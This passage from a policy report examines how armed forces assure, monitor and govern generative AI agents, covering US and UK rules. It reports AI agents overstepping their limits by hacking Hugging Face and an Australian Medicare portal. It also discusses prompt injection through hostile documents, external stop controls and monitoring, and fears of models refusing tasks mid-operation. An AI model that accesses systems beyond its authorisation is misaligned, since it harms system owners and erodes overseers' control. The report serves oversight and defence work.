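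This reply relies on Khlaaf's own principle that safety depends on context, so the two sides agree more than they appear to. They disagree about whether limits on the surrounding system can make up for a component that nobody can trace. Such limits are enough for the summariser's leakage sub-claim, because a model without tools or network access can't send a secret abroad, whatever it learned in training. They can't stop the summariser from omitting something important, since the unit relies on the model's judgement about what matters. Target nomination depends almost entirely on that judgement, so Khlaaf's objection applies fully there.

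The British rules allow an argument that a system is no riskier than the human work it replaces, but Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a yardstick because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Without the tool, though, the linguists would leave 1,800 of the 2,000 documents unread, so even a mediocre summariser may help them find more, and the comparison with people is hard to avoid. The objection still partly holds, because the enemy may be able to influence which documents the model makes look dull, whereas he can't influence which ones a linguist picks at random. A fair comparison therefore has to include hostile documents as well as ordinary ones.

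Khlaaf and her co-authors claim that neural networks can't solve tasks outside their training data. This is doubtful as a general statement about current models, but their argument doesn't depend on it. A very capable model can still have an untraceable history and a failure rate that nobody has measured for the job.

The narrow-use reply has its own practical weakness, because uses rarely stay narrow. A linguist in a hurry will paste a summary into a report, and a neighbouring unit will borrow the tool for a third language. Software can enforce some limits, for example by rejecting documents in other languages and marking every summary as unchecked. Someone also has to check the logs and withdraw approval when the unit no longer keeps to the conditions.

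Narrow cases also take a lot of work. Three hundred graded tests for each of 100,000 custom agents on GenAI.mil would total 30 million tests, or five million hours at ten minutes per test. The department could build full cases only for the agents whose errors might kill someone or expose secrets, and it would first have to identify those agents.

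## Keeping the work going when a model fails or is withdrawn

An assurance case can show that a system is probably fit for a job, but not that it will never fail or that it will still be available next year. A headquarters that relies on a language model to plan its convoys therefore needs one plan for when the model produces wrong routes and another for when it is no longer available.

Resilience in such cases means being able to notice a failure, contain it, continue the work by other means, and restore a state that people have good reason to trust. Each of these abilities depends on a concrete measure that staff have tried out beforehand.

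### Noticing and containing a failure

A language model gives no error message when it is wrong, so staff first need a log to help them notice failures. Ordinary software should record every prompt with its documents, every output and every tool call, with the time, user and model version. If a driver reports that his route crosses a closed bridge, staff can look up which road report the model read and find every other route that relied on it. The agent must not be able to change the log. Because the log contains everything staff have typed or attached, it needs at least as much protection as the most secret document in it.

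A log helps people notice a problem only if somebody looks at it. Software can raise an alert when an agent writes to a new address or opens ten times as many files as usual. A drop in quality is harder to see. To detect one, the headquarters could test the model every morning on 20 routes with known answers. If a supplier's update makes the model fail on one such route in ten, the chance that it fails on at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. This check won't reveal a hostile document, because none of the 20 cases contains one.

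In the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), security agencies from Canada, Australia, the United States, New Zealand and Britain recommend "ongoing visibility" into what AI agents do and advise organisations to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal handles sensitive data, so its custom agents probably already exceed that limit.

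To contain a failure, staff need a way to stop an agent from outside the model, because telling it to stop only adds text to its prompt. The stop should cancel the agent's access to its tools and clear the queue of actions it has already requested. Staff should test how long this takes. At the convoy planners' usual rate of 400 route changes a shift, 25 more go out if the only person with the right password is away for half an hour. Least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task requires, limits the damage those changes can do.

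Stopping the use of a model can also cause harm if nobody has decided what happens next. If it stops while a convoy is on the road, the drivers need to know whether to go on, wait or turn back. They can follow a rule such as "stay on the last route that a person approved" without calling anyone, but the rule fails if that route is the dangerous one.

### Continuing by hand and restoring the system

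If an officer needs 20 minutes to plan a route change by hand, five officers can plan 120 in an eight-hour shift, leaving 280 of the usual 400 undone. The headquarters should decide in advance which changes come first and let the other convoys keep their old routes. Some of the 280 may not matter. The five countries' agencies suggest that organisations consider reducing or dropping low-value processes before giving them to an agent, and rehearsing the work by hand is a good way to identify them.

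Staff lose a skill they don't practise. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an American official who turns away staff whose work hasn't been through AI at least once. He reasonably wants his team to learn a new skill, but under such a rule nobody practises working without AI. Planning by hand one day a month would maintain that skill and show how many routes the officers can manage.

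Staff need to remove any hostile report from the agent's memory and the documents it searches before restarting it, or the agent will read the report again. They also need saved versions of the model, its instructions, the filter settings and the tool permissions. They should restore these as a set, because nobody has tested last month's model with this month's instructions.

Staff also need to repair the effects of the agent's past actions. If the database keeps the old value beside each new one, staff can undo the changes, using the log to see how far back to go. Repair is harder once people have acted on a wrong entry, for example by sending fuel to a depot that no convoy will pass. Software can hold outgoing e-mails for ten minutes, because they can't be taken back once sent. Stopping the agent then also stops any messages still being held. If staff can't find the cause of the failure,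 they can restart the agent with permission to draft routes but not to send them.

### Agents that entered real systems in 2026

Several real failures in 2026 tested these abilities. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a US technology firm. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI then reviewed earlier training incidents and learnt that an agent had entered Australian government websites in June. By October, the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Agents from its competitor Anthropic had also hacked other organisations' websites, but Anthropic told the Australian parliament that it had found no cases involving Australian government sites.

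The best-documented case involves a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the safeguards of the company's public products. The agent was assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of the events below from e-mails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

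| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails an address meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, sees the e-mail | 84 |
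| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney | 109 |

OpenAI evidently had records of what the agent did, since it found the incident by going through old runs. But the records didn't alert anyone at the time. Up to 54 days passed before the security team recorded the incident, and another 29 before the company told the Australians. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said at the hearing that staff had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that without the e-mail the breach might have gone undiscovered.

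Services Australia accounts for only about five of the 88 days, including a weekend. It took the portal offline on the day it confirmed the weakness. The portal only provided statistics, so the agency could probably have closed it on 11 September and investigated afterwards without doing much harm. Closing a hospital's prescribing system before investigating could do more harm than waiting. Staff should know beforehand which systems they may switch off on suspicion alone.

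The incident seems to have done little damage. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, and the agency rated the impact as low. Because the agent lacked the usual safeguards, the case doesn't show how often a product in normal use would do this. It is much better evidence about detection, because OpenAI had the records of the agent's activity and the portal's owner could close it, but the two didn't talk for 83 days. An army whose agents can reach an ally's network would be in OpenAI's position, and it needs a contact there who is available at night.

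OpenAI has since begun monitoring models in real time during tests, with an alarm for improper interactions with the internet. Kwon said this led to a faster response to another breach, which the company reported to the government of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI put the cost of searching about 50 petabytes of old records for such incidents at more than $500,000 a day. At the hearing, Kwon accepted that it is better to warn people early with partial information, and Australia is considering making such reports compulsory.

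### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

An organisation can also lose access to a model that still works as well as ever. According to Anthropic's own court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the US Department of Defense began using the company's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a usage policy specific to government. Anthropic says the department insisted in September 2025 on having the model for "all lawful uses", and that Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

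Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The department replied that a private company can't set government policy, according to Dayanc (2026), in *US judge rules Trump administration’s blacklisting of Anthropic illegal*. It also feared that the restrictions could compromise military operations. Emil Michael, its technology chief, later complained in a television interview that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description doesn't match the petition's account, and public reporting doesn't explain the difference.

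On 27 February 2026, Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. In March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The label, normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results.

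On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, had denied the company a proper hearing and had exceeded its legal authority (National Law Review, *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*, 2026). She also said that the department may choose any supplier it likes.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the second law depends on what a company does, not its motives. Judge Karen Henderson disagreed. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that "a contractor's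 honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" isn't the kind of risk the law covers. The ruling lets the department exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

Both courts discussed whether Claude might stop working during an operation. Lin found that Anthropic had no access to models it had already delivered, and she had seen no evidence of a "kill switch". *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the appeals majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". These positions are compatible, because a model trained to refuse a task can do so without any action by its supplier. A military user can look for such refusals by running its planned tasks beforehand, though it can't try every wording. It should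 test other suppliers' models in the same way.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case. The government urged the judges on 18 November to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Public reporting up to early December shows no decision.

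### What it takes to replace a model

On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order and 39 days after his deadline, the department announced that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, which reprints a BBC report, adds that the reason for the delay is unclear. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown researcher and former US defence official, told the BBC that the time it took shows such models are "not just plug and play". The war and the lawsuits may also have slowed the withdrawal, so engineering alone may not explain the 220 days.

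Accounts of the change also conflict. Michael told reporters on 10 September that the department had moved about 90% of the work to other models, and had moved everything on Maven Smart System, its main platform for organising intelligence, "months ago". People familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff were still using Claude for intelligence work and in operations against Iran in the week before the October announcement. They also said it was part of Maven. Michael and the BBC's sources may have meant different parts of the platform. Either way, anyone replacing a model first needs a list of every place it runs, including contractors' products.

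The convoy planners would then have to redo most of what they had adjusted to the old model. Instructions written for that model may not suit the new one. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the same security warning helped one model and hindered another. Software that reads the model's answers may fail if the format changes slightly. The graded tests and the attacks by skilled testers have to start again, and reviewers must learn how the new model tends to go wrong. Anything that never depended on the model carries over, such as the rule that rejects a route over a bridge too weak for the trucks. A headquarters can change models faster if it relies on such rules rather than on careful wording in the prompt.

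The replacement model may still be better. Michael claimed that soldiers on Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster. But he was defending his own department's decision and gave no figures on accuracy. A former senior defence official told the BBC of concern about the move to OpenAI and other tools.

Michael also called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute. If that model had fallen behind its competitors, soldiers would have had to use a worse tool.

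### Remedies and their costs

Organisations can reduce their dependence on a supplier in several ways, and each has its own gaps.

| Remedy | What it protects against | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | An outage, a dispute, a model that falls behind | Separate tests for every model and update | Weaknesses the models share |
| A model on government hardware | A lost connection, unannounced updates, a supplier who switches off the service | Processors, specialist staff, an ageing model | Faults in the model, a ban by the customer's own government |
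| Contract terms on changes and withdrawal | Sudden changes, short notice | A higher price, fewer willing suppliers | Bankruptcy, a ban, disputes over the terms themselves |

A second supplier is useful only if staff have tested its model on the same task. If grading 300 outputs takes 50 hours and each supplier changes its model four times a year, keeping one model approved takes 200 hours a year, and keeping three approved takes 600. Regrading only the outputs that changed would reduce this considerably. A headquarters could also keep the second model ready for only its ten most important tasks.

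How much a second supplier improves availability depends on how independent it is of the first. A service that is down 1% of the time is unavailable for about 88 hours a year. If two such services fail independently, both are down at once for less than an hour a year. But if a shared data centre causes half of each service's downtime, both are down for at least 44 hours. Buyers should therefore ask where each model runs as well as who made it.

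If the model runs on government hardware, nobody outside can change it, so the assurance case stays valid for longer. However, a frozen model keeps its known weaknesses, and Michael believes that the leading model changes every month or even every week. The department has also admitted that it lacks the computing capacity for its present plans. Government hardware would have helped little in the dispute with Anthropic, because the company already had no access to the delivered models and the customer decided to stop using them.

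A contract can require a supplier to announce changes 90 days ahead, keep the old version running for a year and continue the service for some months after a dispute begins. The supplier has to reserve processors and staff for this and will charge for it. A hospital may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. The Pentagon has much more, and Google and OpenAI now let it use their models for "any lawful government purpose", according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'*. That wording removes one cause of dispute, but it doesn't require either company to give notice before changing a model. Customers and suppliers should also agree on permitted uses before staff come to depend on the model, because a later disagreement would do both sides more harm.

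None of these remedies protects against a weakness that all the models share. International Business Times' *Judge Rules Pentagon Illegally Punished AI Firm Anthropic* reports that government lawyers argued the Pentagon couldn't evaluate Claude like a piece of hardware because AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque". Lin wrote that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. If both are right, changing suppliers gives the department another system it can't fully inspect. The same trick can also work on models from different companies, as it did on some in the contests run by Jain and colleagues.

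At least one fallback should therefore work without a language model. For captured documents, it could be a keyword search and a linguist, and for convoys, it could be the engineers' bridge records and a telephone. The headquarters can test these fallbacks by switching off every language model for a day, including those inside contractors' software. The test might show that the search tool for the bridge records depends on a model.

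## Who decides, under which rules, and who answers

Switching off every language model for a day is a useful test, but somebody must have the authority to order it. Somebody also needs the authority to refuse a tool whose assurance case has a gap. Laws, directives and standards are now meant to settle who holds that authority, but they differ widely in what they can be used to stop.

The instruments differ in whom they bind, whether they apply before a system enters use or only afterwards, what evidence they require, who may waive them, and what happens if somebody ignores them.

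### Gates and guidelines

A gate keeps a system out of use until a named person confirms that it meets a condition. A guideline describes what people should do, but the system can be used whether or not they do it. A rule is therefore a gate only if the system stays off when nobody acts.

A rule's legal rank does not determine whether it can stop a system from being used. A statute may only require a ministry to write a report, while the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, an internal policy, can block an autonomous weapon. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that three senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces use it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for an "urgent military need", so even bypassing it requires an official's approval. A new law requires the department to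 notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, the system concerned and the expected duration.

The authority to operate is a gate too, though it mainly checks how well a system protects its data.

### The American defence act for fiscal 2026

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI security by 16 June 2026, 180 days after the annual defence authorisation act became law on 18 December 2025. The policy must address prompt injection by name, along with jailbreaks, data leakage, tampering and attacks through suppliers. It must also cover staff training and standards for testing, auditing and monitoring.

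The section doesn't set a standard for how well a system must resist any of these attacks, and no system has to wait for the policy. Congress left the standard to the department, which wants to use the tools. The department could comply by telling offices to consider prompt injection, or it could demand proof that a misled agent can't reach a secret file.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Secretary to write a framework of security standards covering risks such as insider threats, poisoned training data and model theft. The Secretary must then change the purchasing rules, or take similar action, to require companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department to follow the framework. Once this requirement is in a contract, the department can enforce it by refusing to buy or by ending the contract.

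Congress set no date for the framework itself, only for a status update after 180 days. It told the Secretary to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. It also wanted the framework to extend existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks how contractors protect data. On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase of that scheme, due in November, to look for ways to reduce the burden on companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

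*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (U.S. Congress, 2025) is the section closest to assurance. It creates a team to write a common framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards, test procedures and security requirements. The team must finish the framework by 1 June 2027, and the Secretary must assess every "major" AI system by 1 January 2028, just over two years after GenAI.mil opened. The section does not require anyone to switch off a system that performs badly or has not been assessed.

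The definition of "major" leaves a lot out because it covers only systems that at least 500 people in the department use each year and that affect an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. A model that 40 officers use to nominate targets doesn't qualify. Basumallik and colleagues make the same objection, that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users.

Custom agents raise a further problem because most would go unassessed if the department counts each one as a system. The department has reported more than 100,000 agents and about 1.7 million users. Even if every user worked with ten agents, the average agent would have 170 users, so no more than about a third of the agents could reach 500 users. If the department instead counts the whole portal as one system, a single assessment could cover both a chatbot for leave requests and an agent that alters stock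 records.

Congress put the chief digital and AI officer in charge of the team, whose purpose is to enable rapid development and procurement, as well as evaluation. Its required members include information officers, acquisition executives and the head of research, but not the independent testing office, which the Secretary may add. One of the team's duties could lead to mandatory approval before use, because it must develop a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses of AI models.

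Congress can set conditions on the military's use of AI when it chooses to. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes two. One bars the Defense Department from using or buying AI from DeepSeek and from countries including China and Russia, unless the Secretary grants a waiver for purposes such as research or counterterrorism. The other limits funding for a command-and-control programme until the Secretary delivers a framework for guiding investments. A model's country of origin is much easier to check than its resistance to hostile text, which may be why Congress restricted origin first.

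### Which deadlines the department met

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the department has met the act's deadlines. The act also ordered a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026, and Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that it existed. They add that the law doesn't require the department to announce it. No public document appears to confirm that the assessment team due on 1 June or the security policy due on 16 June was ready on time.

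A report on the department's AI security was due by 31 August. It must assess current practice, gaps and the use of unauthorised AI software. Congress asked for it to go to two committees, not to the public. The lack of public news about it is therefore weak evidence of delay, but is still inconvenient for suppliers and allies who need to know the rules.

The reporting rule for the assessment team is flawed because it doesn't cover missed deadlines. The Secretary must brief Congress within 30 days of completing each step, such as setting up the team. If he never completes a step, no briefing is required, and members of Congress have to notice the missed date themselves and ask.

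Legislators can put pressure on officials. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate's version of the next defence act would restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. The penalty is crude, but it gives those officials a personal reason to finish the work.

### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

How the department fills the gaps in these laws depends partly on its own AI strategy, which Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026. Basumallik and colleagues quote its motto, "speed wins", and its claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what the people in charge of it want. The strategy also set up a board that can waive requirements that don't come from statute. Those requirements could include internal rules on testing and approval,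 but not the duties in the defence act.

Hegseth has a case, since slow approval carries its own risks. But his claim is general, and whether it is true depends on the use. It is probably true for searching personnel policy. For target nomination, nobody can know whether it is true without the evidence that faster approval would skip.

The strategy is an order from the top of the department, so it will influence officials whenever a law leaves them a choice. According to Lawfare, the assessment framework may turn out less concerned with safety than the wording of section 1533 suggests. There is more agreement on security, according to Lawfare, because Hegseth includes the secure use of AI in what he calls responsible AI. The security policy is therefore more likely than the assessment framework to have some effect.

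Setting the acceptable failure rate before testing is one protection against pressure for speed. Otherwise, an official who wants to approve a tool can find a reason to accept whatever rate the tests show. Khlaaf and Myers West also urge setting the rate in advance, and Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) recommends writing it into the test plan. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and would benefit from more demand for such work, but the advice is good whoever does the testing.

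### What the fiscal 2027 act may add

The next defence act may create a duty to report AI incidents. The two chambers were still negotiating the final text when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* appeared, so the details could change. The fullest public version is the May 2026 subcommittee text of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800*.

The proposal would create one programme for reporting, tracking and fixing AI incidents across the department. Incidents would include any event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits or makes a mission go materially worse. Near misses would count if they could foreseeably have caused significant harm. Staff and contractors could report in good faith without fear of punishment, and Congress would receive yearly figures through 2031.

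Suppose the liaison office's assistant tries to send a convoy schedule to the enemy, and an officer stops the message. The officer would have to report it as a near miss. If a hidden instruction made the assistant leave a bridge out of a summary, that would count too, but it would go unreported unless someone noticed the omission.

For an incident serious enough to need a department-wide response, the House Armed Services Committee's proposal would require a corrective plan and a check that any fixes in it are in place before operational use continues. The official in charge would have more discretion over less serious incidents. That official would also decide how serious each incident is, and therefore whether the stricter requirements apply.

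Another part of the text would have the department update its policies to cover AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about force, including tools for developing targets. Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't cover a model on a staff computer, and the update would close that gap. The department would have a year to make the change and wouldn't have to suspend any ongoing operation in the meantime.

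The other part sets a target of getting new AI systems onto the department's shared platforms within 30 days of public release. The chief digital and AI officer, who leads the assessment of models, would also be responsible for meeting that target. Thirty days may be enough to test a model for one narrow use, with 50 hours of grading and three weeks of attacks by skilled testers, but it isn't enough for thousands of uses. The text also requires the new process to comply with existing rules on testing. If the target conflicts with those rules, somebody will have to miss the target or shorten the tests.

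The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a separate proposal that would give the largest suppliers 72 hours to tell the department about anything that presents an acute national security risk. They would also recertify their security information at least every 90 days. A fixed deadline is appealing because OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia that its agent had entered a government portal. But a supplier might not regard a low-impact intrusion like that one as an acute risk.

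### Roles and approvals in the British directive

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) comes closer to specifying who decides. The ministry calls it the principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. It applies to all the ministry's staff, from researchers to end users, and the ministry expects suppliers to share the work of meeting it.

Each of the ministry's main divisions must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This officer must make sure that each of the division's AI projects has proper ethical assurance and people with defined responsibilities, and that somebody manages the trade-off when military need conflicts with ethical risk. When developers hand a system to an operational unit, the receiving unit's officer must understand and accept the risk. A Responsible AI Senior Officer must also be satisfied that foreign-made AI meets British policy,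 which matters because the ministry may want to use American models. Once a year, the division's board gives the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, a senior civil servant, a statement of assurance backed by auditable evidence.

Every use of AI also needs one of five risk ratings, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. The division decides on minor and moderate risks and may delegate the decision. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the Investment Approvals Committee. Severe and critical risks go to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary and, in exceptional cases, to ministers. AI that contributes to the use of force gets special attention. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must take it out of use until decision-makers at the appropriate level have reviewed it.

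The UK Ministry of Defence requires more senior approval when the residual risk is higher. The difficulty is that this rating assumes the safeguards work, because the ministry defines residual risk as the risk that remains if they are in place "and working as intended".

The assumption that safeguards work as intended hides the main uncertainty about prompt injection. An agent that reads letters from strangers and can send files abroad might pose a severe risk without safeguards. If officials assume that a filter will stop every hostile letter, they might rate the risk as minor and let a local manager approve the agent, even though the filter may catch only some attacks. They could instead rate the agent both with and without the filter, and send it to the approval level that the worse rating requires.

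The likelihood half of the rating has a similar weakness, because a count of past errors doesn't predict a deliberate attack.

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive covers language models that support human resources work and tools that help plan operations, but excludes common office products such as Microsoft's Copilot "where the risk associated with the resulting material is low". This scope is somewhat circular, because somebody must judge the risk before knowing whether the rules on judging risk apply. A summary of captured messages written with an ordinary office tool could be left outside the directive if its author thinks of it as paperwork.

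Projects may also adapt requirements that they can't meet, provided they assess and manage the extra risk. This is sensible for new technology, but it means that someone in the project's own chain of responsibility can grant the waiver. This is harder for outsiders to check because the risk assessment toolkit, Part 2 of the directive, isn't open to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page of a training site made with the ministry's research laboratory. The ministry also has an advisory panel, with members from universities, industry and civil society, which can embarrass a project but can't stop it. The panel had met ten times by the time of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025).

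Some of the directive's duties work more like guidelines in practice. Staff must label documents made with AI, but the ministry doesn't centrally track where they use AI in policy papers, so nothing stops a paper from going out if its author forgets the label.

### Standards and declarations from outside the ministries

ETSI, a European standards body, has published a baseline security standard for AI, EN 304 223. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to retirement. Developers must test a system's security before release, and must treat a major update as a new version and test it again. The retesting rule would help an office whose supplier changes its model several times a year. But the standard is voluntary, and becomes binding only if a law or contract requires it, for instance through a clause that lets a ministry refuse delivery without test results.

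The broadest commitments between states on military AI are political. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, had the support of more than 50 states by the end of 2024. They agree that military AI should have explicit, well-defined uses and be rigorously tested for them, and that forces should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration isn't legally binding, so a state that ignores it risks criticism from its partners but no legal penalty under the declaration itself. The law of war still binds that state, whatever tools its forces use.

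The European Union's AI Act is legally binding and backed by fines, but it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A product sold to both hospitals and armies has to comply for its civilian use. An army may benefit indirectly, because the supplier will already have produced some of the documents the army needs, though these won't cover the risk of an enemy planting hostile text.

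### What practitioners ask for

People who secure critical systems seem to want firmer rules than most of these. *On Large Language Models in Mission-Critical IT Governance* (Esposito, Palagiano and colleagues, 2024) surveyed practitioners who build and run security measures for systems on which national security depends. It asked about their experiences, worries and expectations of using language models to help govern such systems, for example by analysing risks. The practitioners stressed data protection and transparency. The paper concludes that policymakers should create a unified framework with global benchmarks, and that research should pay more attention to accountability.

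A survey like this records opinion, so it can show what worries practitioners but not whether a unified framework would prevent harm or whether a model analyses risks well. It also predates the spread of agents through armed forces, and its subject has become more pressing because the Pentagon is now trying out agents that do part of the compliance work. If a model drafts the risk assessment for another model, a person still has to sign it and should be able to explain every line without asking the model that drafted it.

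### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Before or after deployment | Evidence it demands | Who may waive it | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 | The US Department of Defense | Both, but no system has to wait | Whatever the department's policy asks for | The section names nobody | Questions from Congress |
| Section 1513 | Suppliers, through purchasing rules | Both, once it is in a contract | Compliance with a security framework | The section names nobody, but the department tailors the rules | Ordinary contract remedies |
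| Section 1533 | The US Department of Defense | Mostly after | Assessment of each major system by 2028 | The section names nobody | Questions from Congress |
| January 2026 strategy | The department's staff | Before, in favour of early use | Mainly progress in adoption | The Secretary of Defense | Pressure from superiors |
| Directive 3000.09 | Those who develop and field weapons for the department | Before development and again before use | Realistic tests and senior review | The Deputy Secretary, for urgent need | The weapon stays out of use |
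| JSP 936 | UK Ministry of Defence staff | Both | A risk rating with supporting evidence | Projects may adapt it and manage the added risk | An unacceptable system must stop |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Anyone who adopts it | Both | Security tests, repeated after major updates | Whoever adopted it | Depends on the contract |
| Political Declaration | Supporting states, politically | Both | Tests for well-defined uses | Each state | Criticism |

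The American statutes have the highest legal rank in the table, but sections 1512 and 1533 do not by themselves stop any use of AI. The two rules that can most clearly stop a use are internal directives, which a minister or secretary can rewrite much more easily than a law.

### A commander who can't wait

Suppose a division has to cross a river on Saturday. The enemy has begun to use a dialect that the approved translation tool handles badly. The division intercepts 600 messages a day, and its two linguists can read only 60 of them. A company offers a new model that seems to handle the dialect well, but nobody has assessed it. On Thursday morning, the commander says he wants it running by that evening.

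In an American division, few of the new rules would restrict the translation tool. The assessment framework isn't due until June 2027, and a tool with 30 users wouldn't count as major. Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't cover translation. The department's security policy may cover prompt injection, which is a risk here because the enemy writes every message the tool translates. The biggest obstacle is the authority to operate. The official who grants it would ask whether the model might leak secrets, but could approve the tool without learning whether it translates "bridge" correctly.

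A British commander would face a clearer obstacle, because a translation could lead to a strike, so the use might well rate as severe and need a signature in London. *The UK's AI Principles*, a guide from the same training site, says urgent needs may call for a different approach to handling and owning risk, but also warns that "doing something stupid faster than your opponent is not a strategic advantage".

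Somebody above the commander who isn't responsible for the crossing plan should decide whether he can use the model, because a commander two days from a river crossing is badly placed to judge a tool he already wants. That person has to be available to decide by Thursday evening. Otherwise, somebody may paste the messages into a public chatbot, which would be worse. As the commander argues, without the model 540 messages a day go unread, and one of them may reveal where the enemy has laid mines.

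The linguists could collect some evidence with five hours of work by running 60 old messages with known translations through the model and spending five minutes checking each result. They would otherwise have read roughly 20 messages in that time, assuming each works an eight-hour day. If they find no serious errors, the rate of such errors on similar messages is probably below 5%. That evidence is too weak to support a strike, and it doesn't apply to messages the enemy wrote to mislead the model.

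It may be enough for a narrower use. The approver could let the division use the model on an isolated computer until Sunday night, but only to choose which messages the linguists read first. No translation would reach the targeting staff until a linguist had read the original. The approver would put the reason, conditions and end date in writing, as American law now requires for waivers on autonomous weapons, and send a copy to whoever reviews such decisions.

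That paper also sets out who answers for what. The approver answers for accepting the risk, the officer who ran the test for reporting it honestly, and the commander for keeping to the conditions and for the crossing. The commander can't blame the supplier if he shows a raw translation to the artillery, but he isn't at fault if the test report left out three serious errors.

Emergency waivers can easily become the usual way to admit tools. If a command admits twenty tools a year by waiver and two through full assessment, the assessment has become optional in practice. Someone outside the command should count the waivers. The isolated computer should also shut the model down on Sunday night unless the approver has signed again.

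## Whether the conditions must be met before deployment

People who want armies to adopt generative AI quickly and people who want them to wait disagree mainly about which safeguards must exist before deployment and which can be added later. For example, an officer who approves a translation tool two days before a river crossing accepts little evidence but sets narrow conditions on its use. With more time, he could have required more evidence before approving it.

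People in that dispute tend to mix up three claims: that some uses should never begin, that a use may begin once the deployer has met stated conditions, and that a use may begin now, with safeguards added as problems appear. The last two differ most when nobody knows whether a system is safe. Under the second claim, the system stays off until someone shows that it meets the conditions, while under the third it stays on until someone shows that it does harm.

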